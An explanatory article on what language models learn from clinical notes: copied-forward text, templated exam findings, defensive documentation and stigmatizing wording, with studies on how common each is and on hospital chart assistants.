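# What Language Models Inherit from Clinicians' Notes: Copied Text, Defensive Writing and Stigmatizing Language

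## How do language models come to learn from clinical notes?

A clinical note is a free-text account of a patient's condition and care that a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital chart that also holds test results, orders and billing codes. Since about 2019, researchers have trained language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, on large collections of these notes. Since 2025, several hospitals have also introduced AI assistants that answer staff questions about a patient's notes. Clinicians write under time pressure, for billers and courts as well as colleagues, and models take in the resulting writing habits along with the medical facts.

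Hospital teams write a short entry, called a progress note, on each patient each day. The note below is invented, but it uses common kinds of phrases.

> Hospital day 4. 58-year-old man with diabetes, here for cellulitis of the left leg. Started IV antibiotics yesterday. Claims pain is 9/10, wants oxycodone. Lungs clear, heart regular, abdomen soft and nontender, skin without redness or rash. Left leg redness has drawn back 2 cm from the pen line. I discussed at length the risks of leaving before treatment is complete, including sepsis, amputation and death; patient verbalized understanding and I answered all questions. Continue IV antibiotics, repeat white count in the morning.

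"Started IV antibiotics yesterday" was true on day 2. The author reused the day 2 note, a practice known as copy-forward, without updating that sentence, so a reader on day 4 would think the patient had had one day of treatment instead of three. The examination from "lungs clear" to "redness or rash" comes from a template, prewritten text that the record system inserts. It describes a healthy person and contradicts the next sentence, since cellulitis is a skin infection and the leg is red. *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* includes a made-up discharge summary as an example, with very similar stock wording for the lungs and abdomen.

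The sentence about the risks of leaving is defensive documentation. It may record a real and useful conversation, but its length and its list of possible disasters make most sense as protection in case the patient goes home, loses the leg and sues. The word "claims" hints that he is lying, and researchers class such wording as stigmatizing language. "Rates his pain 9/10" would give the same information without that hint. Apart from all this, the day's new information is a pain score, 2 cm of receding redness and a plan.

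### Who writes notes, and for whom

Clinicians write notes to communicate with each other, to inform patients and to document plans of care, according to Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), who describe a public collection of such notes in *MIMIC-IV-Note*. Clinical notes include admission histories, daily progress notes, radiologists' reports on scans, and discharge summaries, which cover the whole stay and include instructions for the patient to take home.

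Billing staff also read clinical notes, to turn them into codes, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the note does not support the codes. Lawyers read notes after a bad outcome, and patients, in the United States at least, can usually read their own through an online portal. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) lists billing incentives and medico-legal pressure among the causes of note bloat, the growth of notes through text that adds little information.

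The record system makes this growth easy. In Epic, the EHR software used at Stanford, Duke and many other institutions, a clinician can insert a stored block of text, pull in the latest laboratory values automatically, or paste from an earlier note. Epic's database logs which templates and earlier notes went into each new note. This log would be useful for separating new observations from imported text, but as Cahoon and colleagues explain, it lists sources for the whole note, not for each sentence. A model that receives only the note's text has none of this information.

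### What training does

A language model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To train it, developers feed it real text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually followed. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

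loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose the text so far is "abdomen soft and" and the clinician's next word was "nontender". The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training then shifts all the weights very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the cycle repeats over billions of tokens.

Some older models, the best known of which is Google's BERT, learn by filling gaps instead. Their developers hide random words in a passage and train the model to restore them from the words on both sides. These models are good at sorting texts into categories, whereas next-token models can also write.

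Neither version of the calculation refers to the patient. The loss on the sentence about antibiotics falls when the model predicts it well, whether or not the sentence was still true on day 4. A stock phrase that occurs in a million notes also shifts the weights a million times, unless someone removes the duplicates first. Experiments are needed to determine how much of this shows in a trained model's behaviour.

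### Pretraining on a hospital's notes

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model trains on a large amount of unlabelled text. ClinicalBERT, from 2019, is an early example of pretraining on clinical notes. Its developers adapted a BERT-type model to the notes and, according to *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), showed that this improved predictions such as whether a patient would return to hospital. The model was small, with 135 million parameters according to *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, and its notes came from one public collection, MIMIC-III.

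The University of Florida's GatorTron (2022) was much larger than earlier clinical language models. *A large language model for electronic health records* reports training it on more than 82 billion words of de-identified clinical text, in versions of up to 8.9 billion parameters. *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* describes GatorTronGPT, a successor that could generate text, which was trained on the same 82 billion clinical words mixed with 195 billion words of general English.

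NYUTron, a model from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, is the clearest example of the benefit of pretraining on notes. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT-type model to fill in hidden words in 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients, about 4.1 billion words in total. They then trained it further on discharge notes labelled with whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not; 50% is guessing. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled examples to reach an AUC of 75%, while the same network without pretraining needed 100,000.

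Lang1, the NYU group's newer family of models, predicts the next token. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained it on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone records and 627 billion tokens of internet text, so notes made up roughly a ninth of the mixture. Throughout pretraining, they tested it on five hospital questions, including readmission, length of stay and whether an insurer would refuse the claim. Its reading comprehension rose steadily, but its answers to the hospital questions stayed close to chance. The one-billion-parameter version reached a mean AUC of 85.2% only after further training on labelled cases. Pretraining on notes taught Lang1 how notes are written and made later training more efficient, but did not on its own teach it to predict what happens to patients.

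Few hospitals have done this. Privacy rules limit most developers of clinical models to a small set of public collections, as the Lang1 paper points out. Makers of general-purpose commercial models disclose little about their pretraining data. Those models could learn a good deal of medicine from published articles and case reports without training on private charts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suspect this is why large general models could predict deaths in hospital well without extra training.

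### Fine-tuning on notes as model answers

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. For NYUTron's readmission task, the input was a note and the correct answer was a fact from the record. When the task is to write, the correct answer is the clinician's own text, so the model learns to produce whatever clinicians wrote.

In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-NeMo-Instruct, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to write discharge instructions. They took 35,851 discharge summaries from the public collection MIMIC-IV and removed the section addressed to the patient from each one. They then used 28,673 of these summaries to train the model to produce the removed section from the rest of the summary. They trained one version with a 21-word instruction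 and another with a 587-word instruction. They wrote the long instruction after reading through the clinicians' texts for recurring features, such as the greeting at the top and the order of reason for admission, treatment and follow-up.

They then scored the models on 3,621 held-out cases by how closely the output resembled what the clinician had written. The long instruction did better on every measure, raising the score from 8.59% to 26.52% on one that counts shared word sequences. The clinician's text is thus both the training example and the standard for scoring. If a clinician left out a warning or pasted in a paragraph meant for someone else, the model gets credit for doing the same, and readers can't detect the error from this kind of automatic score.

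Notes can also supply both the questions and the answers for training a model to make predictions. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* builds a timeline for each patient from MIMIC-III notes, writes questions about what will happen next, and takes the answers from later in the record.

### Reading at use

A model can also use notes without learning from them. The software places the patient's notes and the clinician's question in the model's context window, the text the model can consider at one time. The model's weights do not change, so nothing carries over to the next patient. But a single odd sentence in one chart can matter here, because the model processes it directly and no mass of other notes dilutes it.

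*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat window inside the patient record that Stanford opened to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers on September 9, 2025. In roughly three months, 1,075 trained users ran more than 23,000 sessions. Summaries were the most common request, at about 30% of queries, followed closely by factual questions such as whether a patient had had recent chemotherapy. The user chooses which types of data to load and from what time range. About 65% of queries came to 120,000 tokens or more, roughly the length of a long novel. When a record is too long to process at once, the system splits it into chunks.

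Duke's assistant, Scout, searches the chart in several steps and links every statement to its source. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users between September 2025 and early August 2026. Use surged after Duke opened Scout system-wide on July 9. Cost affects how much old text such a system reads. The median cost of a task was $1.51 when it covered a patient's whole record and $0.13 when it covered the last 30 days. Between May and July, Duke replaced the "all-time" option with a two-year window.

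*New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data* (Otto, 2026) reported in January that 30 clinicians at Penn Medicine were testing a similar sidebar called Chart Hero. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that ran an open model, Qwen3-235B, on its own computers and had 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations in five months. General-purpose products have followed. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced on September 1 that hospitals could connect Epic to ChatGPT for Healthcare, giving it access to material that includes appointment notes. The connection is read-only, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, so the model cannot change a chart or place an order.

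Scout, Chart Hero and the ChatGPT connection all point the clinician back to the chart, which is a real safeguard against invented statements. It helps much less with the antibiotics sentence, because the link would lead to a real note that a doctor had signed.

### MIMIC, and what it leaves out

Much of the research in this field relies on MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of de-identified databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers anywhere can use it after taking a course in protecting human subjects and signing a data agreement. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the version used to train ClinicalBERT, which includes progress notes and discharge summaries and covers 38,597 adults who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. These patients were very sick,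 with a median age of 65.8 and a hospital death rate of 11.5%. Their notes also come from years when many American hospitals were only starting to use electronic records.

MIMIC-IV is newer. The review *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC-IV* dates its patients from 2008 to 2019, though Alqahtani and colleagues give 2022 as the last year. The notes are released separately and consist of 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. They don't include daily progress notes, where clinicians copy sentences like the one about antibiotics from day to day. The curators replaced every name, date or other identifier with three underscores, and a model will also learn that pattern unless someone removes it.

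MIMIC-III also lacks provenance metadata, so when Cahoon and colleagues tried to strip copied and templated text from it, they had to rely on counting repeated passages. Its notes also come from a single hospital, which has its own templates and phrasing. How much this matters depends on the task. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested Lang1 on MIMIC-III readmissions, a version fine-tuned on New York notes came within 1.2 points of one fine-tuned on the Boston notes themselves. That result is reassuring for predicting readmission, but we can learn little from it about wording, the thing most likely to differ between hospitals.

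### Clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions, warnings or recommendations about a patient. NYUTron, for example, predicts the risk of readmission from the discharge note when the doctor signs it. NYU Langone Health's *Creating foundational AI models for the health system* described it as in use in the system's hospitals soon after the 2023 paper. Some of the automatic jobs that Stanford runs on the ChatEHR platform also provide decision support. One screens inpatients for possible hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the flags on which they gave feedback, and 20% of the patients they confirmed were later referred to hospice. Chart Hero also provides decision support when a doctor asks it to suggest possible courses of action.

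Scout's developers don't class it as decision support, since it does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Duke still sent it to its oversight committee for algorithm-based decision support before the wide launch, which seems right. A doctor who reads in a summary that the patient started antibiotics yesterday may well decide to keep him in the hospital two more days, even though the software recommended nothing.

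## How much of a note is copied, templated or written for self-protection?

The outdated sentence about antibiotics in the invented note matters because doctors often reuse text. In the American hospitals that researchers have studied, well over half of the text in a typical progress note was not typed by its author that day. Software can detect copying and templating, so the measurements of both are fairly good. There is less evidence on whether the notes are accurate, and very little on how much clinicians write to protect themselves.

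### Counting repeated words

The largest count comes from Penn Medicine, a hospital system in Philadelphia. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104,456,653 notes (about 33 billion words) that staff there wrote about adult patients from 2015 through 2020. They counted a word as duplicate if it was part of any ten-word sequence that had already appeared in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicates. Slightly more than half of these came from the same author's earlier text and the rest from a colleague's.

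If the day 2 note on the cellulitis patient also contained "58-year-old man with diabetes, here for cellulitis of the left leg. Started IV antibiotics yesterday," the program would mark the whole passage, because those 15 words make six overlapping windows and all of them match. If the doctor had rewritten everything except the four-word antibiotics sentence, the program would have missed it, though the error would be just as serious. The program also can't recognize paraphrase, so the true share of repeated information is probably higher than half. But it sometimes counts text as copied from a colleague when two people used the same template.

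In the four most common note types, the share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection starts in January 2015 and notes from that year had fewer earlier notes to match. Penn's hospitals also changed record systems in 2017.

Estimates of copying depend heavily on the method. In *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017) describe an older study of Veterans Affairs records that looked for matches of at least 40 words and found copied text in 9% of progress notes. Their own program looked for sentences without new information, which made up 61% of outpatient notes and 68% of inpatient notes among 500 transplant patients in Minnesota.

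Outpatient notes have also become longer. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) examined 2.7 million notes from office visits at Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew by 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Where the same author had written the patient's previous note, the median share of text identical to that note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. Multiplying these medians suggests that the typical note gained roughly 185 repeated words and 55 new ones over the decade.

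### A 1,000-word note

Epic also counts how many characters of each note the author typed, pasted or pulled in automatically. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang et al., 2017) used these counts to study inpatient notes by students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and hospitalists (doctors who work only on the wards) at the University of California, San Francisco. Across 23,630 notes from eight months of 2016, clinicians typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%, according to Miller's *Copy, paste, repeat*. *How Original*, a conference abstract on the same notes, gives 18%, 50% and 33%. The abstract counts text from the author's previous note or from another source, such as an imaging result, as copied. Imported text includes template wording, laboratory results and vital signs that the system fills in.

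In a 1,000-word note, then, the doctor typed about 180 words and pasted 460, and the system inserted 360. For the cellulitis patient, the typed words might be his pain score, the observation that the redness had receded by 2 cm, and the day's plan. The pasted words would probably include the story of his admission and most of yesterday's assessment, and the inserted words his blood results, his drug list and a templated examination with normal findings. A person or model that reads five such daily notes takes in 5,000 words, of which doctors typed about 900.

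Typed text is not necessarily new information, and an imported value such as this morning's white cell count may be the most important number in the note.

The mixture also varies a good deal between settings. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined 60,127 progress notes written from 2017 to 2022 in a medical intensive care unit, also at Oregon Health & Science University. The copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The table converts the three sets of figures to a 1,000-word note.

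| Setting | Source | Typed | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical wards, San Francisco, 2016 | Wang and colleagues | 180 | 460 | 360 |
| Office visits, Oregon, 2018 | Rule and colleagues | 294 | 147 | 559 |
| Intensive care residents, Oregon, 2022 | Grattan and colleagues | 90 | 560 | 330 |

The last row comes to 980 because the published shares add up to 98%. Office notes are mostly template text, which makes sense for visits months apart, while residents who write about the same patient every morning mostly copy earlier text. The attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, wrote much shorter notes and copied only 17% of the text.

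### Does the note match what happened?

Grattan and colleagues also checked copied text for errors. One reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes written by residents in 2022 with the orders, drug records and imaging reports of the previous 24 hours. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not list. Only 58 were outdated statements. In one of these cases, the team had restarted dobutamine, a heart drug, after the patient got worse, but the note still described the team as stopping it because the patient had improved.

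Outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text, but omissions and contradictions were not. The reviewer did not check typed text, so we can't tell whether residents would have made fewer mistakes writing from scratch. The error rate was also about three times that in an earlier study. Still, some of these mistakes are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whose admission note included a plan to give heparin to prevent blood clots. Doctors pasted the plan forward for four days, but nobody ordered the drug, and the patient later returned to hospital with a clot in the lungs.

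Templates may also document an examination that never took place. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, sent trained observers to shadow nine residents through 180 visits at two emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. The observers recorded the conversations and ticked off each part of the physical examination as it happened. To keep behaviour natural, the researchers told the residents they were studying how doctors spend their time. Twelve residents originally took part, but three withdrew after learning the real purpose.

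The researchers first checked the review of systems, a list of questions about symptoms, organ by organ. The typical note documented 14 body systems, while the recording supported 5. The recordings corroborated 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. Much of the gap came from a stock statement that all other systems were negative. It appeared in 97 notes, and the researchers took it as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. Without that statement, the figure rises to 54.2%. For the physical examination, the observers corroborated 760 of 1,429 systems, or 53.2%, even though they counted a single manoeuvre as an examination of the whole system.

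The unsupported examinations were mostly of parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers did not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the residents examined the parts of the body relevant to the complaint and used the template to fill in the rest.

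UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* overstates the results of this research. The researchers studied two sections of the note, and an uncorroborated finding is not necessarily false. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who could miss a manoeuvre that a doctor would notice. A resident may have gone back to the bedside alone, and the attending who also signed the note may have examined the patient separately. Even when nobody looked in the patient's ears, "ears normal" is probably correct, but neither a reader nor a model can distinguish it from a statement based on an examination.

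Primary care notes from Veterans Affairs clinics show a similar pattern. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared the notes from 49 visits with 11 clinicians against transcripts of video recordings. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers could not find in the transcript. Some of it may have been true, since a doctor can listen to a patient's lungs without saying anything. The omissions are harder to explain. When the clinician brought up a psychological or social issue, 92% of notes included it, compared with only 45% when the patient brought it up.

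The best evidence of false information in notes comes from an earlier study that Weiner and colleagues describe. Researchers sent trained actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians, who did not know which patients were actors. Over 105 visits, the physicians documented 181 false findings (about 1.7 per visit) and left out 455 findings that they should have recorded (about 4.3 per visit).

### Time

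Doctors mostly blame time pressure. In the interviews for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians said they sometimes forgot to update copied text, especially when they were busy. All of them agreed that copying can increase errors.

*Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 billion outpatient notes in Epic. By April 2023 the average note had 5,002 characters and took 4.8 minutes to write. That is more than 1,000 characters a minute, several times faster than most people type, which suggests that clinicians were assembling notes from existing text more than writing them.

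In the Oregon intensive care unit, residents wrote longer notes on days when they had more of them to write, and a larger share of the text was templated. Copying rose only slightly. A template saves the author the effort of deciding what to leave out, but it gives the next reader more to read. Steinkamp and colleagues calculated that a doctor at Penn with ten patients in a day would have to go through about 85 single-spaced pages to read the patients' records.

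### Billing rules

In 1995 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public insurance programmes, tied payment to documentation. A doctor's fee depended partly on how much history and examination the note contained, so documenting more body systems could raise the fee. The old numerical standards in emergency medicine encouraged copying and box-ticking, according to *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*.

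Billing and legal rules shaped the templates directly. One surgeon interviewed for *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* described building the standard progress note by going through the financial and legal requirements and trying to meet them all. The surgeon found it odd that skin had to be listed as a separate system to count. That may be how "skin without redness or rash" ends up in the chart of a man with a skin infection. Another surgeon defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!"

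CMS changed the rules for office visits on January 1, 2021. Since then, the fee has depended on either the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time the doctor spent that day, as *Outpatient Visit Current Procedural Terminology Code Level Selection Trends in Hand Surgery* explains. Doctors still document the history and examination where medically appropriate, but no longer have to record a set number of items. Emergency departments got similar rules on January 1, 2023.

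Office notes grew longer after billing rules changed in 2021, which suggests that the rules were not the main cause of long notes. Bartelt and colleagues found an 8.1% increase in length between May 2020 and April 2023, although about 40% of clinicians shortened their notes. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, followed 18,392 physicians who used Cerner, a competing record system. A year after the change, these doctors spent between 7 and 16 seconds less on documentation per visit, depending on specialty. CMS had predicted a reduction of 19 seconds, and documentation time was already falling before the change.

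The old rules may still be to blame. Hospitals may have kept the templates they built for those rules, and billing staff may have kept asking for the same things. One surgeon complained of having to record details of wound cleaning that coders insisted on but that probably weren't required. Bartelt and colleagues also found that organizations that cut back on copying and on tools for inserting chart data had shorter notes. But the rules changed nationwide at once, so there is no unaffected group of American clinics to compare with.

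In February 2022, notes averaged 5,070 characters among the American customers of the software company Epic and 1,800 among its customers elsewhere, according to figures in *Impact of a Standardized Note Template on Note Length* (Kleinschmidt and Twedt, 2022). The difference suggests that something about the United States makes notes longer, but payment, law and language all differ between countries, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

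Most of the notes in MIMIC date from before the 2021 reform, so language models trained on them learned from notes written under the old rules.

### Fear of lawsuits

American doctors have a legal reason to write notes that protect themselves. Documentation problems play a part in 10–20% of malpractice suits, according to *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022), which uses cases from a legal database to show what goes wrong. In one, emergency physicians advised transferring a child with abdominal pain to a children's hospital. The mother chose to drive him there herself, signed a form acknowledging that this was against medical advice, and stopped at home on the way. The child died of a ruptured appendix. The court held the original physician partly liable because, apart from the form, there was no record that anyone had really explained the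 danger. In another case, a patient with a severe headache signed a similar form, left, and died of a ruptured aneurysm, and the verdict was $9 million.

A doctor who has read these cases will write "I discussed at length the risks of leaving" and name the risks. Ghaith and colleagues recommend documenting such discussions, but they also advise relying less on templates, because a lawyer can use one absurd sentence, such as "moves all 4 extremities" in an amputee's chart, to persuade a jury that the doctor was careless. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains the long accounts of conversations better than it explains normal exam findings filled in by a template.

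Insurers' figures also give doctors a reason to write more. Candello's *For the Record* (2024) found documentation failures in nearly one in five of more than 65,000 malpractice cases that closed between 2014 and 2023. The odds of a payment were twice as high in cases with such failures, but this is a correlation, and careless notes may often go with careless treatment. CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, used Candello's data in an April 2026 article that warns of documentation becoming "a defensive reflex". Among cases that closed without payment, those with documentation failures cost an average of $67,000 to defend, against $44,000 for the others. The article argues for clearer notes, not longer ones, but a doctor who sees those figures could easily conclude that longer notes are safer.

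Interviews confirm that clinicians write defensively. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 interview-based and other qualitative studies on how the fear of lawsuits and complaints affects care. Clinicians mentioned extra documentation more often than any other change in their practice. A midwife in New Zealand said, "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself". Few clinicians could point to a lawsuit or complaint of their own, and their fear seemed to come largely from stories about other people.

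Fear of lawsuits was only one reason for the extra writing. Danish family doctors described long lists of negative findings as defensive, but they also complained about government demands for quality data. Only one of the 17 studies was American, and ten were about childbirth, where damages can be unusually large. So the review shows that defensive documentation exists and is widely recognized, but it gives little evidence of how common it is on American medical wards.

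Nobody seems to have measured what share of a note's text is defensive. Surveys in which 80–90% of clinicians report practising defensively are about medicine in general, and their results shift with the wording of the question. Estimates exist for spending, including one cited by CRICO in which 2.9% of costs at three hospitals were completely defensive and about 13% partly so. Notes are harder to measure because software can detect copying from ten repeated words but can't detect why a sentence was written, and many sentences have more than one motive. Claims that models pick up defensive habits from notes therefore lack a figure for how common those habits are. There also seems to be no figure for how much of what clinicians add when they edit AI-drafted notes is defensive.

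### The case for copying

Steinkamp and colleagues consider duplication too widespread to be misconduct. They see it as doctors' rational response to software that requires a new document for every visit and every author. Some facts about a patient stay true for years, and if the doctor does not carry them forward, the next reader has to search hundreds of old notes for them.

They showed the trade-off by counting how many notes a reader must open to find 500 words of new text. Notes on telephone calls contain little duplication but average only 42 new words, so the reader needs about a dozen. An admission note has 798 new words, so one is enough. Progress notes fall in between, because they are repetitive but keep most of what matters in one place. Wang told Miller that he wasn't against copying as such, and that "judicious copying" was the best policy for the time being.

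Some hospitals have banned copy-paste. According to Grattan and colleagues, the bans reduced readmissions, so copying does seem to do harm, but the bans did not last. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a single shared document for each patient, which everyone edits and which keeps old versions for legal purposes. A doctor could then correct "started IV antibiotics yesterday" once, and no outdated copy would remain in the current text. Several such systems existed by 2022, but few hospitals used them.

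## How common is stigmatizing language, and does it change care?

Copied and templated text fills most of a typical progress note, but stigmatizing language takes up far less room. In the invented note on the cellulitis patient, the only example is the word "claims". The reported share of notes containing stigmatizing language ranges from under 1% to 71%, mostly because researchers disagree about which words to count. Most of the large studies, however, found more of it in notes about Black patients. Only a few experiments have tested whether it changes what the next clinician does.

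### Doubt, blame and maligning

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, divide stigmatizing language into three kinds. Doubt is wording that questions whether the patient's account of symptoms or history is true. Blame attributes missed treatment or a bad outcome to the patient's failings and leaves out obstacles to care. Maligning covers insults, stereotypes and judgemental descriptions of someone's behaviour or background. The examples below, slightly shortened, come from fictional cases that the researchers wrote to test how wording affects the medical advice language models give.

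| Kind | Stigmatizing wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | is insisting that his pain is "still a 10" | still has 10/10 pain |
| Blame | intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy | unable to take his diuretics consistently because he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy |
| Maligning | is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently | has 8–10 pain crises a year and usually needs opioid medication in the ED |

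The neutral wording in the last two rows is also more useful. A doctor who knows that the man can't easily get to the pharmacy can arrange a delivery, and a count of pain crises explains why he keeps coming to the emergency department (ED).

The three kinds draw on earlier schemes, including McArthur and colleagues' taxonomy in *How Words Discredit* (2026). Park, Saha and colleagues divided the language differently in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (2021). They read 600 notes by 138 physicians and found five kinds of negative language, including portraying the patient as difficult and presenting a decision as the doctor's alone. A phrase of the latter kind might contain no insult and express no doubt about the patient, so whether it counts as stigmatizing depends on the scheme.

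### The main counts

Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes on 29,783 patients at a Massachusetts academic hospital in 2018. Their word list, which included "noncompliant", "belligerent" and "drug seeking", came from published guides to respectful language about diabetes and drug use, and from studies of chronic pain. The search flagged 1,197 notes, or 2.5%. Stigmatizing terms about the patient's own condition appeared in 6.9% of notes on patients with diabetes, 3.4% of notes on patients with substance use disorder and 0.7% of notes on patients with chronic pain.

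In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) searched the notes of 18,459 patients in Chicago for 15 descriptors, such as "aggressive", "hysterical" and "refuse". They trained a program on hand-labelled sentences to tell negative uses from positive or irrelevant ones. About one patient in twelve had at least one negative descriptor, and "refused" was the most common.

The largest study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025), looked only at language expressing doubt about patients. It analysed 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians at Johns Hopkins wrote between 2016 and 2023. The researchers searched for words that question a patient's honesty, such as "claims", "insists" and "malingering" (faking illness), and for phrases like "poor historian", meaning a patient who gives an unclear account. A classifier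 then judged each match in context. It would count "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which makes the patient sound demanding but not dishonest. Only 0.82% of notes contained language that undermined the patient's credibility.

There is less evidence on children. Sun and colleagues included 2,197 patients under 18, of whom 169 (7.7%) had a negative descriptor, slightly below the share among adults. Some of the wording in children's charts is about parents, as in "mother declines vaccines", an example from *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* (Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues, 2023). *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review by Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024), describes interviews with 20 staff members about a children's emergency department. The staff discussed racial bias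 in how clinicians document suspected abuse, including labels such as "difficult patient", but interviews can't show how often such labels appear.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, found expressions of doubt in 71.0% of 54,936 admission notes from three Philadelphia hospitals, nearly 90 times the share that Beach and colleagues found. The difference comes almost entirely from two ordinary words, "denies" and "reports", which each appeared in 42% of the notes (many notes had both). "Claims" appeared in 0.27%.

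Lee and colleagues included these words because linguists class them as evidentials, expressions that mark information as second-hand. Before using a term, they read 25 sample passages containing it and kept it only if at least 80% fitted the definition. This check confirms that "reports" marks information as coming from someone else, but not that the writer disbelieved the patient or that a reader would infer disbelief. The researchers call for more work on both points. Doctors have written "denies chest pain" for generations as the standard way to record that a patient doesn't have any.

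In the invented cellulitis note, Himmelstein's and Sun's searches would both miss "claims pain is 9/10", because neither list contains "claims". Lee's search would flag it, and Beach's classifier probably would too. If the doctor had written "reports pain of 9/10", only Lee's search would still flag it.

Searching notes for listed words also counts many harmless uses as stigmatizing. Harrigian and colleagues collected 10,244 passages containing listed words from Johns Hopkins progress notes and MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, and clinicians and research assistants labelled each one. For the words about compliance, 29% of the passages from Johns Hopkins and 44% from MIMIC were neutral or positive, such as "continues to be compliant with aspirin regimen".

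Himmelstein and colleagues' table lists "control" 14,634 times and "failure" 25,899 times, far more than 1,197 flagged notes could plausibly contain. Most were presumably in phrases like "pain control" and "heart failure", but the article doesn't explain which uses counted towards the 2.5%.

Rates also depend on whether a study counts notes or patients. Gwan, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing Language and the Association with Patient‐Related Factors*, found listed terms in the records of 128 of 1,433 pregnant patients with diabetes, or 9%. Patients with more notes have more chances to be counted. If 1% of notes contained such a term at random, a patient with 20 notes would have an 18% chance of having at least one such note (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real notes are not independent, because doctors copy text forward, so a single "claims" from the day of admission may count again in each later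 day's note.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | Words that undermine credibility, judged in context | 0.82% of notes |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Words from published language guides and studies | 2.5% of admission notes |
| Sun and colleagues | 15 descriptors, judged in context | about 8% of patients |
| Gwan and colleagues | Listed terms | 9% of patients |
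| Lee and colleagues | 13 terms, including "denies" and "reports" | 71.0% of admission notes |

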